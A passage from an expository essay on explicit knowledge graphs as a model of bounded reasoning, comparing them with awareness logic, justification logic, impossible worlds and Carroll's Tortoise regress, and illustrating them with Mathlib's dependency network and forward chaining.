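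The nodes of the graph are statements, such as "2^43112609 − 1 is prime", which mathematicians in 2011 knew was true. They also knew that the first prime larger than 2^43112609 − 1 is prime, which is trivial. The two numbers differ in how many other questions about them were easy to answer. The last digits of the powers of 2 repeat in the order 2, 4, 8, 6, and 43,112,609 is one more than a multiple of 4, so 2^43112609 ends in 2 and the record prime ends in 1. A similar calculation shows that the record prime leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. For the next prime, mathematicians could say only that it ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9.

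Aaronson concludes more broadly from such cases that only a small part of knowledge consists of knowing that particular statements are true. Knowing Spanish or the rules of bridge, for example, means being able to answer a large and perhaps unlimited range of questions in a reasonable time. A graph of statements covers only that small part. It can contain the rule "every number above 10 that ends in 0 is composite", but it has no node for the ability to apply the rule to new numbers.

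### Why efficiency does not settle single cases

Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. This standard applies to infinite families of questions, and one question can belong to several families. For example, "Is 432,150 composite?" belongs to the family "Is the large number N composite?", which people find hard, and to the family "Is N, which ends in 0, composite?", which they find easy. Aaronson concludes that a person knows the answer to a question if they recognise that it belongs to a family for which they have a fast method. Someone who does not notice the final 0 may not know the answer.

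Ordinary chess raises another difficulty because it has only one board size, 8 by 8. Computer scientists have proved that no efficient algorithm plays perfectly on boards of every size, which explains why knowing the rules does not bring perfect play on all boards. But efficiency is defined by how the number of steps grows with board size, so the definition does not rule out the fixed number needed for an 8 by 8 board, which Aaronson supposes is about 10⁶⁰. He replies that results about growth are usually a good guide to practice, and that we can rely on them until a particular case proves otherwise.

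This reply is reasonable for chess, but every node in a graph is a single statement, such as "3871 is composite", and for single statements we need a budget in steps or seconds. Complexity theory can then explain why some families of questions soon exceed any realistic budget. Aaronson thinks complexity theory has not come close to solving the problem of logical omniscience, and that it handles only the limiting case in which the questions grow without bound.

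### Other models of explicit knowledge

Logicians have proposed several other ways to separate what an agent explicitly knows or believes from what merely follows.

| Model | The agent explicitly knows or believes A if | Closest counterpart in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| List of sentences | A is on the agent's list | Statements marked as known |
| Belief base | A is in the agent's base | Statements marked as known |
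| Awareness | A is true in every world the agent considers possible, and the agent is aware of A | All the nodes, known or only considered |
| Algorithmic knowledge | The agent's algorithm answers "yes" when given A | Statements reachable through held inferences |
| Impossible worlds | A is true in every world the agent considers possible, including some that break the laws of logic | Statements only considered |

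**Lists and belief bases.** A list can match the known nodes of any graph exactly. Aaronson calls this solution "vacuous" because it does not help explain how or why someone knows what is on the list. Lorini's belief bases are lists too, but they also determine what the agent implicitly believes. Suppose Ann's base contains "today is Sunday" and "Ben believes that today is Sunday", while Ben's contains only "today is Sunday". Their common ground is that the library is closed on Sundays. Then both implicitly believe that the library is closed today, and Ann implicitly believes that Ben implicitly believes it too. Neither explicitly believes that the library is closed today, because that statement is in neither base.

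*From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of theories of belief change, cites several researchers who prefer belief bases to the deductively closed sets that the most influential of these theories requires. Unlike the graph, a belief base does not show which entries the agent started from and which it inferred. Its entries can also be false. In *Graded Distributed Belief* (2025), each entry is weighted by how strongly the agent believes it, and one agent's entries may contradict each other. This suits belief, but an agent cannot know two contradictory statements.

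**Awareness.** Fagin and Halpern's awareness logic works well when a fact has slipped someone's mind. Kubono and Tojo describe a woman who is reading a cookbook and not thinking about her smartphone. She knows the phone's colour implicitly, and she knows it explicitly as soon as someone asks. Their repair for the exam student who is stuck on the angle of 30 degrees uses three worlds:

- In the actual world, the angle is 30 degrees, and the intermediate result that the student has overlooked is true.
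- In another world, the angle is 30 degrees but the intermediate result is false. The student is not thinking about the intermediate result, and so cannot tell this world from the actual one.
- In a third world, the angle is not 30 degrees. In the world without the intermediate result, nothing would allow the student to rule this one out.

Explicit knowledge then depends on every world the agent can reach by combining such steps, including, for this student, the third world. *On Translating Epistemic Operators in a Logic of Awareness* (2026) uses the same models and combines steps in the same way.

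In these models an agent is aware of a sentence if it is aware of all the basic statements in it. A tautology is true in every world, so the agent explicitly knows every tautology, however long, that is made up of basic statements it is aware of. The graph does not have this problem, because a tautology has to be a node before the agent can know it.

Fagin and Halpern's own logic is more flexible, since the modeller can choose any set of sentences for the agent to be aware of. Lorini objects that this leaves "awareness" ambiguous. It can mean having thought of a sentence, but Fagin and Halpern also suggest it could mean being able to work out within a time limit whether the sentence is true, which is close to DragonGod's definition. Rossi reports Konolige's more basic objection that if the modeller can choose the sentences freely, the possible worlds aren't essential and a list would do just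 as well.

In models of **algorithmic knowledge**, an agent has an algorithm that answers "yes", "no" or "?" to each sentence. In *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge*, Pucella replaces the algorithm with rules for inferring new facts from old ones. Each rule has a finite set of premises and one conclusion, like an edge of the graph. The agent starts with the facts it observes.

Pucella's example is an eavesdropper who intercepts two encrypted messages. The first contains a secret, and the second contains the key to the first. He has the secret in the sense that it is part of a message he intercepted, but he cannot read it and does not explicitly know that he has it. Then he intercepts the key to the second message, so he can unlock that message, take out the key inside, and read the secret. A program can efficiently find a derivation of any conclusion these rules lead to, so the eavesdropper's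 knowledge passes Aaronson's test.

However, the rules are general, while a held inference connects particular statements. Pucella's agent explicitly knows everything that its rules can derive, in any number of steps. If the rules let it derive "not not A" from A, it knows infinitely many sentences, whereas the reachable part of a graph is always finite.

**Impossible worlds.** Hintikka suggested in 1975 that an agent may consider a world possible even though it is logically impossible. The modeller can simply list which sentences are true in such a world. Impossible worlds are a natural way to represent open mathematical questions. Someone who does not know whether 3871 is prime considers two worlds possible, one where it is prime and one where it is composite. Halpern and Pucella extend the idea to several numbers. An agent that wonders whether each of ten numbers is prime starts with 2¹⁰,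 or 1,024, worlds, one for each combination of answers. Only one of these worlds is logically possible. Each time the agent works out whether a number is prime, it rules out half of the remaining worlds.

The graph represents the same uncertainty with far fewer parts, since ten statements marked as only considered are enough. But impossible worlds show which combinations of answers the agent still thinks possible, which marks on single statements do not. Halpern and Pucella admit that it is not always clear which impossible worlds to include. If the agent understands multiplication, it is odd to include a world where 3871 is prime but 7 × 553 is still 3871. They avoid this by leaving the details of multiplication in these worlds unspecified.

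Halpern and Pucella compared models of knowledge based on lists, awareness, algorithms and impossible worlds. All four can represent an agent that knows any given finite set of sentences, but only if the agent may rule out every possible world. If at least one must remain, everything the agent knows has to be consistent in the awareness and impossible-worlds models, while the list and algorithm models still allow contradictions.

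They recommend choosing a model based on what one wants to explain. Suppose Alice wants to know whether Eve has decrypted a message. If Eve is using one of a few known algorithms, algorithmic knowledge is a good choice. If Alice has no idea how Eve works and cares only about the result, a list or an awareness model is better. Alice can also use a graph without knowing Eve's method, as long as she has some idea of which statements and inferences Eve has available.

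### One statement or two

The nodes of the graph are sentences, but many philosophers hold that people know propositions, the contents that sentences express. For Stalnaker, a proposition is the set of possible worlds where a sentence is true. Mathematical truths are true in every world, so they all express the same proposition. Rossi gives the example of "2² = 4" and "8 and 9 are the only two consecutive perfect powers", where a perfect power is a number such as 2³ or 3². On this account, a child who knows that 2² = 4 also knows the fact about perfect powers, which nobody proved until 2002.

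Stalnaker replies that the child does not know that the sentence about perfect powers expresses this proposition. Rossi answers that this reply does not remove omniscience. Suppose someone knows of each axiom of arithmetic that it expresses a necessary truth. It follows that every theorem also expresses one. In a possible-worlds model, the person knows whatever follows from what they know, so they know this about every theorem.

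A stronger reason not to treat equivalent sentences as one node is that the agent would then know every consequence of what it knows. Suppose that B follows from A. Then A is logically equivalent to "A and B", so if equivalent sentences were the same node, an agent who knew A would also know "A and B", and therefore surely B. The only way to merge all equivalent sentences and avoid this result is to deny that people who know "A and B" know B. Almost everyone accepts that they do, so the graph needs separate nodes for at least some equivalent sentences.

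It is less clear whether "snow is white and grass is green" and "grass is green and snow is white" should also be separate nodes. The philosopher Jeffrey King holds that propositions have the same structure as sentences, so these are two different propositions. Critics think this draws too many distinctions, because the sentences seem to mean the same thing. Kit Fine's truthmaker semantics draws fewer. It identifies the content of a sentence with the states that make it true, so the two sentences about snow and grass have the same content. But it still distinguishes "2² = 4" from "a boron atom contains five protons", because the first is true because of arithmetic and the second because of physics.

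In a graph of sentences, "A and B" and "B and A" are two nodes. Hobson's graph joins them with an edge for the rule that swaps the two sides. This can require many nodes, since ten statements joined by "and" can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. Sorting the parts alphabetically would save space by giving all the orders one node. This would not bring back omniscience, because sorting is quick and never merges "A" with "A and B".

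Merging sentences that differ only by double negations is riskier. Rossi points out that someone may accept "not not A" without realising that A with 100,000 negations in front of it is also true. A computer can count the negations easily, but a person will probably lose track. It is therefore safer to give equivalent sentences separate nodes unless the agent would see at a glance that they are equivalent.

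Definitions can also merge sentences by accident. Logicians often treat "A or B" as an abbreviation of "not (not A and not B)". The two are then the same sentence, so an agent cannot know one without the other, even though students have to learn that they are equivalent. Pucella recommends giving "or" its own symbol, as Hobson's graph does.

### Hopelessly irrational agents

If every sentence is a separate node, nothing so far prevents an agent from knowing "snow is white and grass is green" without knowing "snow is white". Levesque criticised lists of sentences for this kind of freedom. Rossi reports that the philosopher Timothy Williamson makes a similar complaint about impossible worlds. A modeller can make an agent fail to draw any given inference by adding one suitable world, so the model fits all possible data and explains very little.

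The usual reply is to add conditions, such as requiring that whoever knows "A and B" also knows A and knows B. Rossi treats this condition as a special case because it does not seem to call for any inference. If you know that the naked mole-rat is a mammal and is cold-blooded, you already know that it is cold-blooded. The condition also keeps the graph finite, because A and B are each shorter than "A and B". But a rule that leads from A to "A or B" would add new sentences forever. It would also fail for someone who has no concept of being cold-blooded, since they can know that the naked mole-rat is a mammal without knowing that it is a mammal or cold-blooded.

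Levesque objects that such conditions are chosen without any principle, so they merely replace an arbitrary list of sentences with an arbitrary list of conditions. The graph model can choose conditions by how much computation they require. This principle justifies single-step conditions on statements already in the graph, but not conditions that may need long derivations.

Real people sometimes fail even these conditions. Rossi mentions the view that the mind is divided into separate frames, so that someone can believe A in one and "if A then B" in another without putting them together. The student who worked out that 7 × 143 = 1001 without thinking of her earlier implication may be such a case. The conditions therefore describe what one can expect from a competent reasoner better than they describe everyone.

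A trained logician can follow a proof that a beginner cannot, and Rossi notes that a single logic for both would have to describe the beginner. Such a logic would keep almost no principles except the one that leads from "A and B" to its parts. Kubyshkina and Petrolo describe the whole problem as finding the right balance between idealisation and the agent's logical abilities. A graph describes one agent at a time, so each agent can have its own budget and conditions. But Williamson's complaint then applies, because a suitable graph can fit almost any pattern of answers. A graph predicts what an agent will know only if the budget is set beforehand and there is some account of which inferences the agent will make.

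## Edges: what it is to hold an inference

Two people can know the same statements and have different graphs. Suppose Mira and Tom both know "7 × 13 = 91", "a product of two whole numbers above 1 is not prime" and "91 is not prime". Mira inferred the last statement from the other two. Tom read it in a book and has never connected it with the multiplication. Their graphs have the same nodes, but only Mira's has an edge leading to "91 is not prime".

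If someone asks Mira why 91 is not prime, she can give a reason. If she finds a mistake in her multiplication, she knows which other statement to re-examine, while Tom has no reason to reconsider anything. A possible-worlds model cannot represent this difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justification Logic* (2011) says that people who have to explain how they know Abraham Lincoln was tall will mention books they have read or photographs they have seen, not that he was tall in every situation compatible with their knowledge. Edges record such reasons, and so show which statements depend on which.

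### Valid, known and inferred

Take two statements A and B. It is easy to run together three facts about them:

- The inference from A to B is valid. This means that B follows from A, whether or not anyone has noticed. It is an edge of the full derivation graph.
- The agent knows the conditional "if A then B". The conditional is a statement, so it is a node of the agent's graph.
- The agent infers B from A. This is something the agent does. An edge of the agent's graph records that the agent has recognised the step.

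An agent can know a conditional "if A, then B" even when B does not validly follow from A. A visitor who has read the notice outside a museum knows that if it is Monday, the museum is closed, but "the museum is closed" does not logically follow from "it is Monday" alone. The inference becomes valid when the conditional is added as a second premise. The visitor may know both premises and still walk to the museum on Monday because he has not put them together. A child can also infer "18 is even" from "17 is odd" without ever having considered a sentence with "if" in it.

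A reasoner can also hold an inference without having drawn its conclusion. The student who worked out that 7 × 143 = 1001, for example, did not think of her earlier implication.

For a logically omniscient agent these differences disappear, because it knows every valid conditional and every conclusion that follows from what it knows.

### Carroll's regress

Turning each inference into a statement does not remove the need for edges. Suppose we replaced an edge in Mira's graph with one more known statement, "if 7 × 13 = 91 and a product of two whole numbers above 1 is not prime, then 91 is not prime". Lewis Carroll showed why this fails in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a short dialogue from 1895.

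Achilles has three statements from a proof by Euclid in his notebook:

- A: things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: the two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: the two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B, but not yet Z, and challenges Achilles to force it to accept Z by logic. The argument then goes as follows:

1. The Tortoise does not accept the conditional "if A and B are true, Z must be true". Achilles calls on it to accept this conditional, which they label C. The Tortoise agrees as soon as he has written it down.
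2. Achilles says that Z follows from A, B and C. The Tortoise replies that this is another conditional, D: "if A and B and C are true, Z must be true". Someone who did not see that D is true could accept A, B and C without accepting Z.
3. The Tortoise accepts D as well. Achilles declares that logic now leaves it no choice. The Tortoise asks him to write that down too, as a further conditional, E, which leads from A, B, C and D to Z.

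Months later Achilles is still writing. By the Tortoise's count they have reached step 1,001, with several million to come.

The notebook is a graph with nodes and no edges. Forward chaining from A, B and C stops at once because the reasoner holds no inference to follow. Adding D, E or even infinitely many conditionals would change nothing. A single edge from A and B to Z makes Z reachable in one round, without C.

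Early in the dialogue, the Tortoise asks Achilles to imagine a reader who accepts that Z follows from A and B but does not accept A and B themselves. Such a reader holds an inference without knowing its premises, like the mathematicians who knew what would follow from Goldbach's conjecture. Achilles mistakenly describes this reader as someone who accepts a conditional. Once he treats readiness to infer as acceptance of one more sentence, the Tortoise can accept every sentence he offers without inferring anything.

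### Replies to the Tortoise

According to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (Abeles and Moktefi, 2017), nobody replied to Carroll's dialogue of the same name in his lifetime, although another paradox he had published a year earlier drew immediate responses from logicians. Philosophers have since discussed the dialogue widely without agreeing on a solution. In 1999 Takahiro Isashiki reviewed the earlier attempts, concluded that all of them failed, and proposed another.

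Platonic Realms' *Carroll's Paradox* gives the usual answer from logic, that a formal system needs rules of inference, such as modus ponens, as well as axioms, and that these rules are not statements of the system. This is correct for formal systems, but it leaves open what it is for a person to have a rule. If having a rule means believing the sentence "from A and 'if A then B', one may infer B", then the Tortoise can accept this sentence too and ask for another that applies it to the triangle.

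Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles* quotes the philosopher Peter Winch's view that learning to infer is more than being taught how statements are logically related: "it is learning to do something". Winch concluded more generally that we cannot capture the correct use of rules in a further set of rules. On this view, an edge records that an agent can take a particular step, not that the agent believes something. However, the ability to infer is general, while an edge connects particular statements. A person who can use modus ponens can use it on sentences nobody has ever written down. The graph therefore records particular results of this ability, but not the ability itself.

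One could also deny that the Tortoise accepts C. Part of understanding "if A and B, then Z" is being ready to go from A and B to Z, so anyone who agrees to C and then refuses Z has not understood the word "if". This is plausible for someone who is considering A, B and C together, as the Tortoise is. It cannot be the whole explanation for bounded agents, because the museum visitor understands "if" and still failed to connect the notice with the day of the week.

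### Being aware of every premise

Models of explicit knowledge can represent the premises carefully but still leave out the act of inferring. Fagin and Halpern's awareness logic can count a consequence as explicit knowledge even when the agent is unaware of the premises. Kubono and Tojo revised it to exclude such cases, including that of the exam student stuck on the angle of 30 degrees.

But for Kubono and Tojo, being aware of a statement only means having it in mind, without judging whether it is true. In their model of the last step of the proof, the student is unaware only of the statement that two angles of the triangle add up to 60 degrees. If someone asked "Do these two angles add up to 60 degrees?", the student would become aware of it and, by the model's definitions, would at once explicitly know that the angle in the exam question is 30 degrees. In general, an agent that is aware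 of every basic statement explicitly knows everything it implicitly knows.

In a graph, the question would add one node, marked as only considered. The student would still have to use the rule about exterior angles to infer that the sum is 60 degrees, and then infer the answer from that sum. Kubono and Tojo describe agents who have already finished reasoning, and they deliberately leave the reasoning out of their models, so nothing in those models corresponds to an edge.

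### Reasons written as terms

Justification logic is a family of logics that can express an agent's reasons. In place of the K F of ordinary epistemic logic, "the agent knows F", it has t:F, "t is a reason for F". Here t is a term, an expression built from simpler reasons. Letters such as x and y stand for unspecified reasons, and constants such as a and c stand for unanalysed reasons, typically reasons for accepting an axiom. The earliest of these logics, Sergei Artemov's logic of proofs (1995), was about mathematical proofs. Kurt Gödel had suggested a similar format in a 1938 lecture that was not published until 1995.

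The central principle is the application axiom:

s:(A → B) → (t:A → [s·t]:B)

If s is a reason for "if A then B" and r is a reason for A, then s·r is a reason for B. Studer, in *Justification Logic*, paraphrases this as an everyday argument: A, since r; if A then B, since s; thus B, since s·r. This axiom has the same form as the distribution axiom, K(A → B) → (K A → K B), except that it keeps track of where the conclusion came from.

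To write Mira's inference in this notation, let M be "7 × 13 = 91", R the rule about products, and N "91 is not prime". She has a reason x for M and a reason y for R, and the constant c is her reason for the conditional M → (R → N). Applying c to x gives a reason for R → N, and applying that reason to y gives a reason for N.

| Term | Statement it supports | Counterpart in Mira's graph |
|---|---|---|
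| x | M | A starting point |
| y | R | A starting point |
| c | M → (R → N) | No node, because the edge does this work |
| c·x | R → N | No node, because this is halfway along the edge |
| [c·x]·y | N | The conclusion with its support |

The term [c·x]·y contains the same information as an edge from M and R to N. It also shows where Achilles went wrong. The constant c supports a conditional, so on its own it is another entry in the notebook. The dot represents the inferring, which is an operation on reasons rather than a further statement. The Tortoise accepts every statement but never combines them. One justification logic describes the opposite kind of agent, which has no constants and accepts no axiom as justified, but can still combine any reasons it is given.

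A reason for one sentence need not be a reason for a logically equivalent sentence. Fermat's Last Theorem and "0 = 0" are logically equivalent in the sense that both are provable, but a proof of "0 = 0" is not a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Justification Logic* shows that a reason x for P need not be a reason for "P and P". If c is a reason for P → (P → (P and P)), the term for "P and P" is [c·x]·x. The extra effort is tiny here, but the supplement also considers a sentence that repeats P once for every elementary particle in the universe.

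Justification logic differs from the graph in that its application axiom holds for all terms, whether or not the agent has put them together. If the museum visitor has a reason x for "it is Monday" and a reason y for the conditional on the notice, then y·x is a reason for "the museum is closed", even while he is walking there. If every axiom has a constant, there is also a term for every theorem of the logic. So the terms describe the reasons available to an agent. Describing the inferences the agent actually holds requires a finite list of the terms it has built so far.

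### A test for logical omniscience

Artemov and Kuznets used these terms to test whether a system for describing knowledge makes agents logically omniscient. They assume that if a system contains the statement that an agent knows F, the statement should be informative enough for someone to obtain a proof of F at a reasonable cost. "Reasonable" means that the cost grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the statement. The test comes in two versions:

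- To pass the weak test, the system must have a reasonably short proof of F for every true statement in it that the agent knows F.
- To pass the strong test, there must also be an efficient algorithm that constructs a proof of F from that statement.

The effort required depends on the length of the whole knowledge statement, which can include a reason, not only on the length of F. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, but stating it did not help anyone prove it. By contrast, the proof term that the program Coq produced for the Four Colour Theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map, contains everything a computer needs to check the theorem, though hardly any human could use it this way.

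Ordinary epistemic logics almost certainly fail both the weak and the strong test. In these logics, K F is only one symbol longer than F, and K F is a theorem whenever F is. If such a logic passed the weak test, every tautology would have a short proof. That would imply NP = co-NP, which means, roughly, that if every "yes" answer to a family of questions has short, easily checked evidence, so does every "no" answer. Passing the strong test would imply P = NP, so such evidence would be easy to find whenever it is easy to check. Complexity theorists have long expected both equations to be false.

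It does not help to assume only that the agent knows the axioms. The agent can still derive that it knows each theorem, so the theorems stay the same and their proofs only become longer. What helps is to put more information into the knowledge statement. Artemov and Kuznets do this in stages. Suppose an agent derives F from three axioms by using modus ponens twice:

| Information in the knowledge statement | Example | Result |
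|---|---|---|
| Only that the agent knows F | K F | Fails both versions, unless the equations above hold |
| The number of steps | K₅ F | Passes the weak test if the size of a proof is its number of lines |
| The shape of the derivation | [(• · •) · •] F | Passes the weak test even if the size of a proof is its length in symbols |
| The shape and the axioms used | [(c · a) · b] F | Passes the strong test |

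In the third row, someone looking for the proof still has to guess which axiom replaces each dot. Nothing is left to guess in the last row, which is a restricted form of the logic of proofs where each constant stands for only one axiom.

A graph that shows the full support of a statement contains as much information as the last row only if each edge is easy to check. If an edge could stand for a derivation of any length, as in the full derivation graph, an agent could hold one edge from the axioms of mathematics to Fermat's Last Theorem. The support would be very short and give no help in finding a proof. A held inference should therefore be a step the agent can check within its budget.

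The test's result depends on how one measures size. If every proof had size 1, any system would pass the weak test. Counting steps works only if writing the number n adds n to the length of the statement, as tally marks would, and Artemov and Kuznets admit that the number of lines in a proof is useless as a measure of real computation. Because the test applies to whole systems of description, it cannot show whether a particular person has missed a step.

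The most serious limit of explicit knowledge graphs is that the test covers only what an agent knows without assumptions. Mira's knowledge that 91 is not prime rests on two starting points that are not axioms of logic. Most of what people know also rests on such starting points, and Artemov and Kuznets leave these cases to future work.

### Forgotten proofs

People often remember a theorem but not its proof. If someone has forgotten a proof of Pythagoras' theorem that they once worked through, their graph still contains the node for the theorem but no longer contains the edges leading to it.

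One option is to count memory as a premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses evidence that something is a proof, such as a referee's report on a paper or the output of a proof-checking program. A memory of having checked a proof can also be such evidence. Let r be the memory, and let x be the forgotten proof of F. Then r is a reason for "x is a proof of F". If a is a reason for the principle "if x is a proof of F, then F is true", then a·r is a reason for F. The term a·r is short however long the forgotten proof was.

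The drawback is that people rely on memory even within a proof. By line 40, most readers are trusting their memory of line 3. If every such case needed a premise about memory, nearly all mathematical knowledge would rest partly on claims about the reader's own mind. It is simpler to treat a remembered theorem as a starting point and record where it came from. The agent can then use the theorem as before, but no longer knows which lemmas it depended on, so it cannot tell whether an error in one of them affects the theorem.

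Artemov and Kuznets are stricter about what counts as knowledge gained by reasoning. They say that a child who has learned a non-losing strategy for tic-tac-toe by rote has trusted an announcement. To know in their sense that the strategy never loses, the child would need enough information to reconstruct the proof. By this standard, most mathematicians who rely on Fermat's Last Theorem do not know it through their own reasoning. The theorem is indeed a starting point in these mathematicians' graphs, but that is no reason to remove its "known" mark.

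### Conclusions with two routes

Suppose Mira also finds that 91 is missing from a table of all the primes below 100. Her graph now has two edges leading to "91 is not prime". Most justification logics have an operation, +, for combining reasons. If s is a reason for F, so is s + t, for any t. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to owning two volumes of an encyclopedia. If one volume contains enough evidence for F, so does the set.

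This is weaker than having two routes. If t is a weather report, s + t is still a reason for "91 is not prime". The sum describes the position of someone who knows that the evidence is in one of two books but has forgotten which. The graph has a separate edge for each successful argument, so Mira can see that if one failed, she would still have the other.

A second route to a statement can even decide whether someone knows it. In an example from the philosophers Alvin Goldman and Saul Kripke, a driver unknowingly passes through an area full of fake barns, none of them red, and sees a real barn that is red. Seeing a barn shape does not seem enough for him to know that it is a barn, because he could easily have been looking at a fake. But he does know that it is a red barn, and it follows that it is a barn.

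In justification logic, the barn shape gives the driver a reason u for "it is a barn", and he also has a reason v for "it is a red barn". The constant a is a reason for "if it is a red barn, it is a barn". He therefore knows that it is a barn through the combined reason a·v, but only believes it through u. In the graph, "it is a barn" is marked "known" because of the inference from "it is a red barn". A model with a single K for knowledge cannot distinguish these two reasons.

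### Inferences made by habit

Many people see that a large number ends in 0 and call it composite without thinking of any rule. Whether they hold the inference depends on what "recognised" means. If recognising required having the rule in mind, almost nobody would hold the inferences they use most often. Carroll's regress could also arise again, since they would need to recognise that the rule applies.

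A more useful condition is that the conclusion must depend on the premise. Suppose someone looks at 83,190 and says "composite". If she would take it back on learning that the last digit was really a 1, her conclusion depends on the 0, and her graph should contain the edge from "ends in 0" to "composite". Another person might call every large number composite. He is right about 83,190, but his answer doesn't depend on the final 0, so his graph lacks that edge. We can often tell the two apart by changing the premise and asking again. This is harder when someone has several habits that lead to the same answer.

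### Whose inferences are in Mathlib?

Mathlib, the main library of mathematics for the proof checker Lean, provides a complete record of what depends on what, which most mathematics lacks. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analyses the library as it stood on 2 February 2026. It counts 308,129 declarations, of which 79.1 percent are theorems and most of the rest definitions. An arrow leads from one declaration to another if the first uses the second. There are 8,436,366 arrows, about 27 per declaration. The arrows run from conclusions to premises, the opposite direction to the edges of an explicit knowledge graph.

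Lean automatically inserted 6,257,832 of these links, or 74.2 percent, and they do not appear in the source code. For example, to prove that a + 0 = a, an author writes the name of one earlier result, and Lean adds links to the declarations that specify which addition "+" means and which zero "0" means. The theorem that no natural number is less than itself has one mathematical premise, that n + 1 ≤ n is never true. Lean adds two more links, one for the symbol "<" and one for its meaning for natural numbers.

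These links influence which declarations look important. The most frequently used declaration, with 89,936 incoming arrows, interprets numerals such as 0. The Chinese remainder theorem, a standard result of number theory, is not among the top 100.

The 8.1 percent of arrows that come only from a theorem's statement do not represent inferences. They link the theorem to concepts its statement needs to make sense. For instance, one cannot say that the empty list has length 0 without mentioning length. Another 43.9 percent of arrows come only from proofs, and 48.0 percent come from both. So even for the Lean system, the number of arrows overstates how many premises its inferences have.

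The automatic links in proofs belong in the agent's graph if the agent is Lean together with its library, because the program carried out those steps, but not if the agent is the person who wrote the theorem. A mathematician who reads "a + 0 = a" understands which addition it means without inferring it. Li and colleagues suggest the remaining 2,178,534 arrows as a closer approximation to the dependencies that people intended.

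That number is probably still too high for the authors. Many Lean proofs call a command, simp, which searches for earlier results that simplify an expression. Li and colleagues count a link as automatic only if it comes from the mechanism that interprets symbols such as "+" and "0". Results that simp found therefore seem to count as explicit, although the author may never have looked at them. Lean also generates some whole proofs. Where a textbook would prove a theorem about multiplication and add "similarly for addition", a program generates the addition version. It does this for more than 13,000 declarations. But the authors also hold inferences that the library lacks, such as a second proof they never wrote up.

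Nobody knows all of Mathlib, so one might treat its contributors as a single agent whose graph contains all of their edges. This agent can reach conclusions that no contributor can reach alone. If one contributor holds only the inference from A to B and another holds only the inference from B to C, neither can get from A to C without the other's step. Either can look up the missing step in the library and, once they understand it, add it to their own graph.

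## How reasoning adds to the graph

A graph grows when its agent draws an inference. The agent that wonders whether 3871 is prime has still not divided it by 7. Suppose it now does the division and gets exactly 553, so that its graph gains the statement "3871 = 7 × 553". It also knows that a product of two whole numbers above 1 is not prime. From these two statements it infers "3871 is not prime". This inference has four parts:

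1. The agent chooses a set of premises P from its graph, here the equation and the rule about products.
2. It applies a rule of inference to P and gets a conclusion c.
3. It adds c to its statements, unless c is already there, and adds the pair (P, c) to its held inferences. If it knows everything in P, it marks c as known.
4. It pays for the step out of its budget.

If the agent doesn't know all the premises, reasoning adds an edge to the graph but no knowledge, as when mathematicians worked out what would follow from Goldbach's conjecture. An agent can also gain knowledge without adding an edge. The student had already noticed that 1001 is not prime if 7 × 143 = 1001, so once she knows the premise, she only has to follow that edge and mark its conclusion as known.

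### Forward chaining with counters

Forward chaining follows all the held inferences as far as they lead. Rechecking every inference in every round wastes time, so programs usually keep a counter for each inference:

1. Set each inference's counter to its number of premises, and put the starting points in a queue.
2. Take the next statement from the queue and subtract 1 from the counter of every inference that has it as a premise.
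3. When a counter reaches 0, put that inference's conclusion in the queue, unless it has been there before.
4. Stop when the queue is empty.

Suppose an agent knows that some number n is divisible by 6 and by 5, and holds five inferences:

- (a) from "divisible by 6" to "even"
- (b) from "divisible by 6" to "divisible by 3"
- (c) from "even" and "divisible by 5" to "ends in 0"
- (d) from "ends in 0" and "divisible by 3" to "divisible by 30"
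- (e) from "divisible by 30" and "divisible by 7" to "divisible by 210"

| Statement taken from the queue | Counters that change | Conclusion added |
|---|---|---|
| Divisible by 6 | (a) 1 → 0, (b) 1 → 0 | Even; divisible by 3 |
| Divisible by 5 | (c) 2 → 1 | None |
| Even | (c) 1 → 0 | Ends in 0 |
| Divisible by 3 | (d) 2 → 1 | None |
| Ends in 0 | (d) 1 → 0 | Divisible by 30 |
| Divisible by 30 | (e) 2 → 1 | None |

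The queue is now empty. Inference (e) still lacks a premise, so the agent does not learn whether 210 divides n. The five inferences have eight premises in total, and the program subtracted 1 seven times. It can never subtract more times than there are premises, so the running time grows only in proportion to the size of the graph.

### The cost of drawing every conclusion

Computing the closure is also feasible for many general rules, such as "if x divides y and y divides z, then x divides z". With 1,000 numbers, there are a billion ways to fill in x, y and z, which a computer can handle. The process has to end because the rule never introduces a new number.

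A rule that builds longer statements is much worse, even if the rule is simple. Suppose an agent knows ten statements and in each round joins every pair with "and", counting "A and B" separately from "B and A" and allowing "A and A". The process never ends, and the agent has 110 statements after one round, 12,110 after two, and 146,652,110 after three.

In propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", an agent therefore cannot list everything that follows and can only ask whether a particular statement does. Checking every combination of true and false always gives the answer, but each additional basic statement doubles the number of combinations. Some programs are much faster on most practical problems, but a method that was efficient on every problem would imply that P = NP, which is unlikely.

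First-order logic adds "every" and "some", which most of mathematics needs. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it follows from given premises. A program that lists all possible proofs will eventually find a proof of any statement that follows, but it may run forever if the statement doesn't follow. An agent that has searched for a year without finding a proof therefore can't tell from the search whether one exists.

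### Eight million implications from 10,657 proofs

A small explicit graph can yield many more implications when computing its closure takes little computation. In the Equational Theories Project, the team directly proved 10,657 implications, 0.13 percent of the 8,178,279 true ones, and the rest follow from those.

The law x = (y ◇ x) ◇ ((x ◇ z) ◇ z) implies x = y, a result that took a computer search to find. Swapping the two sides of every ◇ turns the law into x = (z ◇ (z ◇ x)) ◇ (x ◇ y) and leaves x = y unchanged, so the reversed law also implies x = y, without another search. Since x = y holds only if there is a single element, it implies every law on the list. By chaining, both longer laws also imply every law on the list.

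All this takes very little computation. To find everything that one law implies, a program follows at most 21,314 arrows, which are the direct implications and their mirror images. Doing this for all 4,694 laws takes about 100 million steps, or roughly a second on an ordinary computer.

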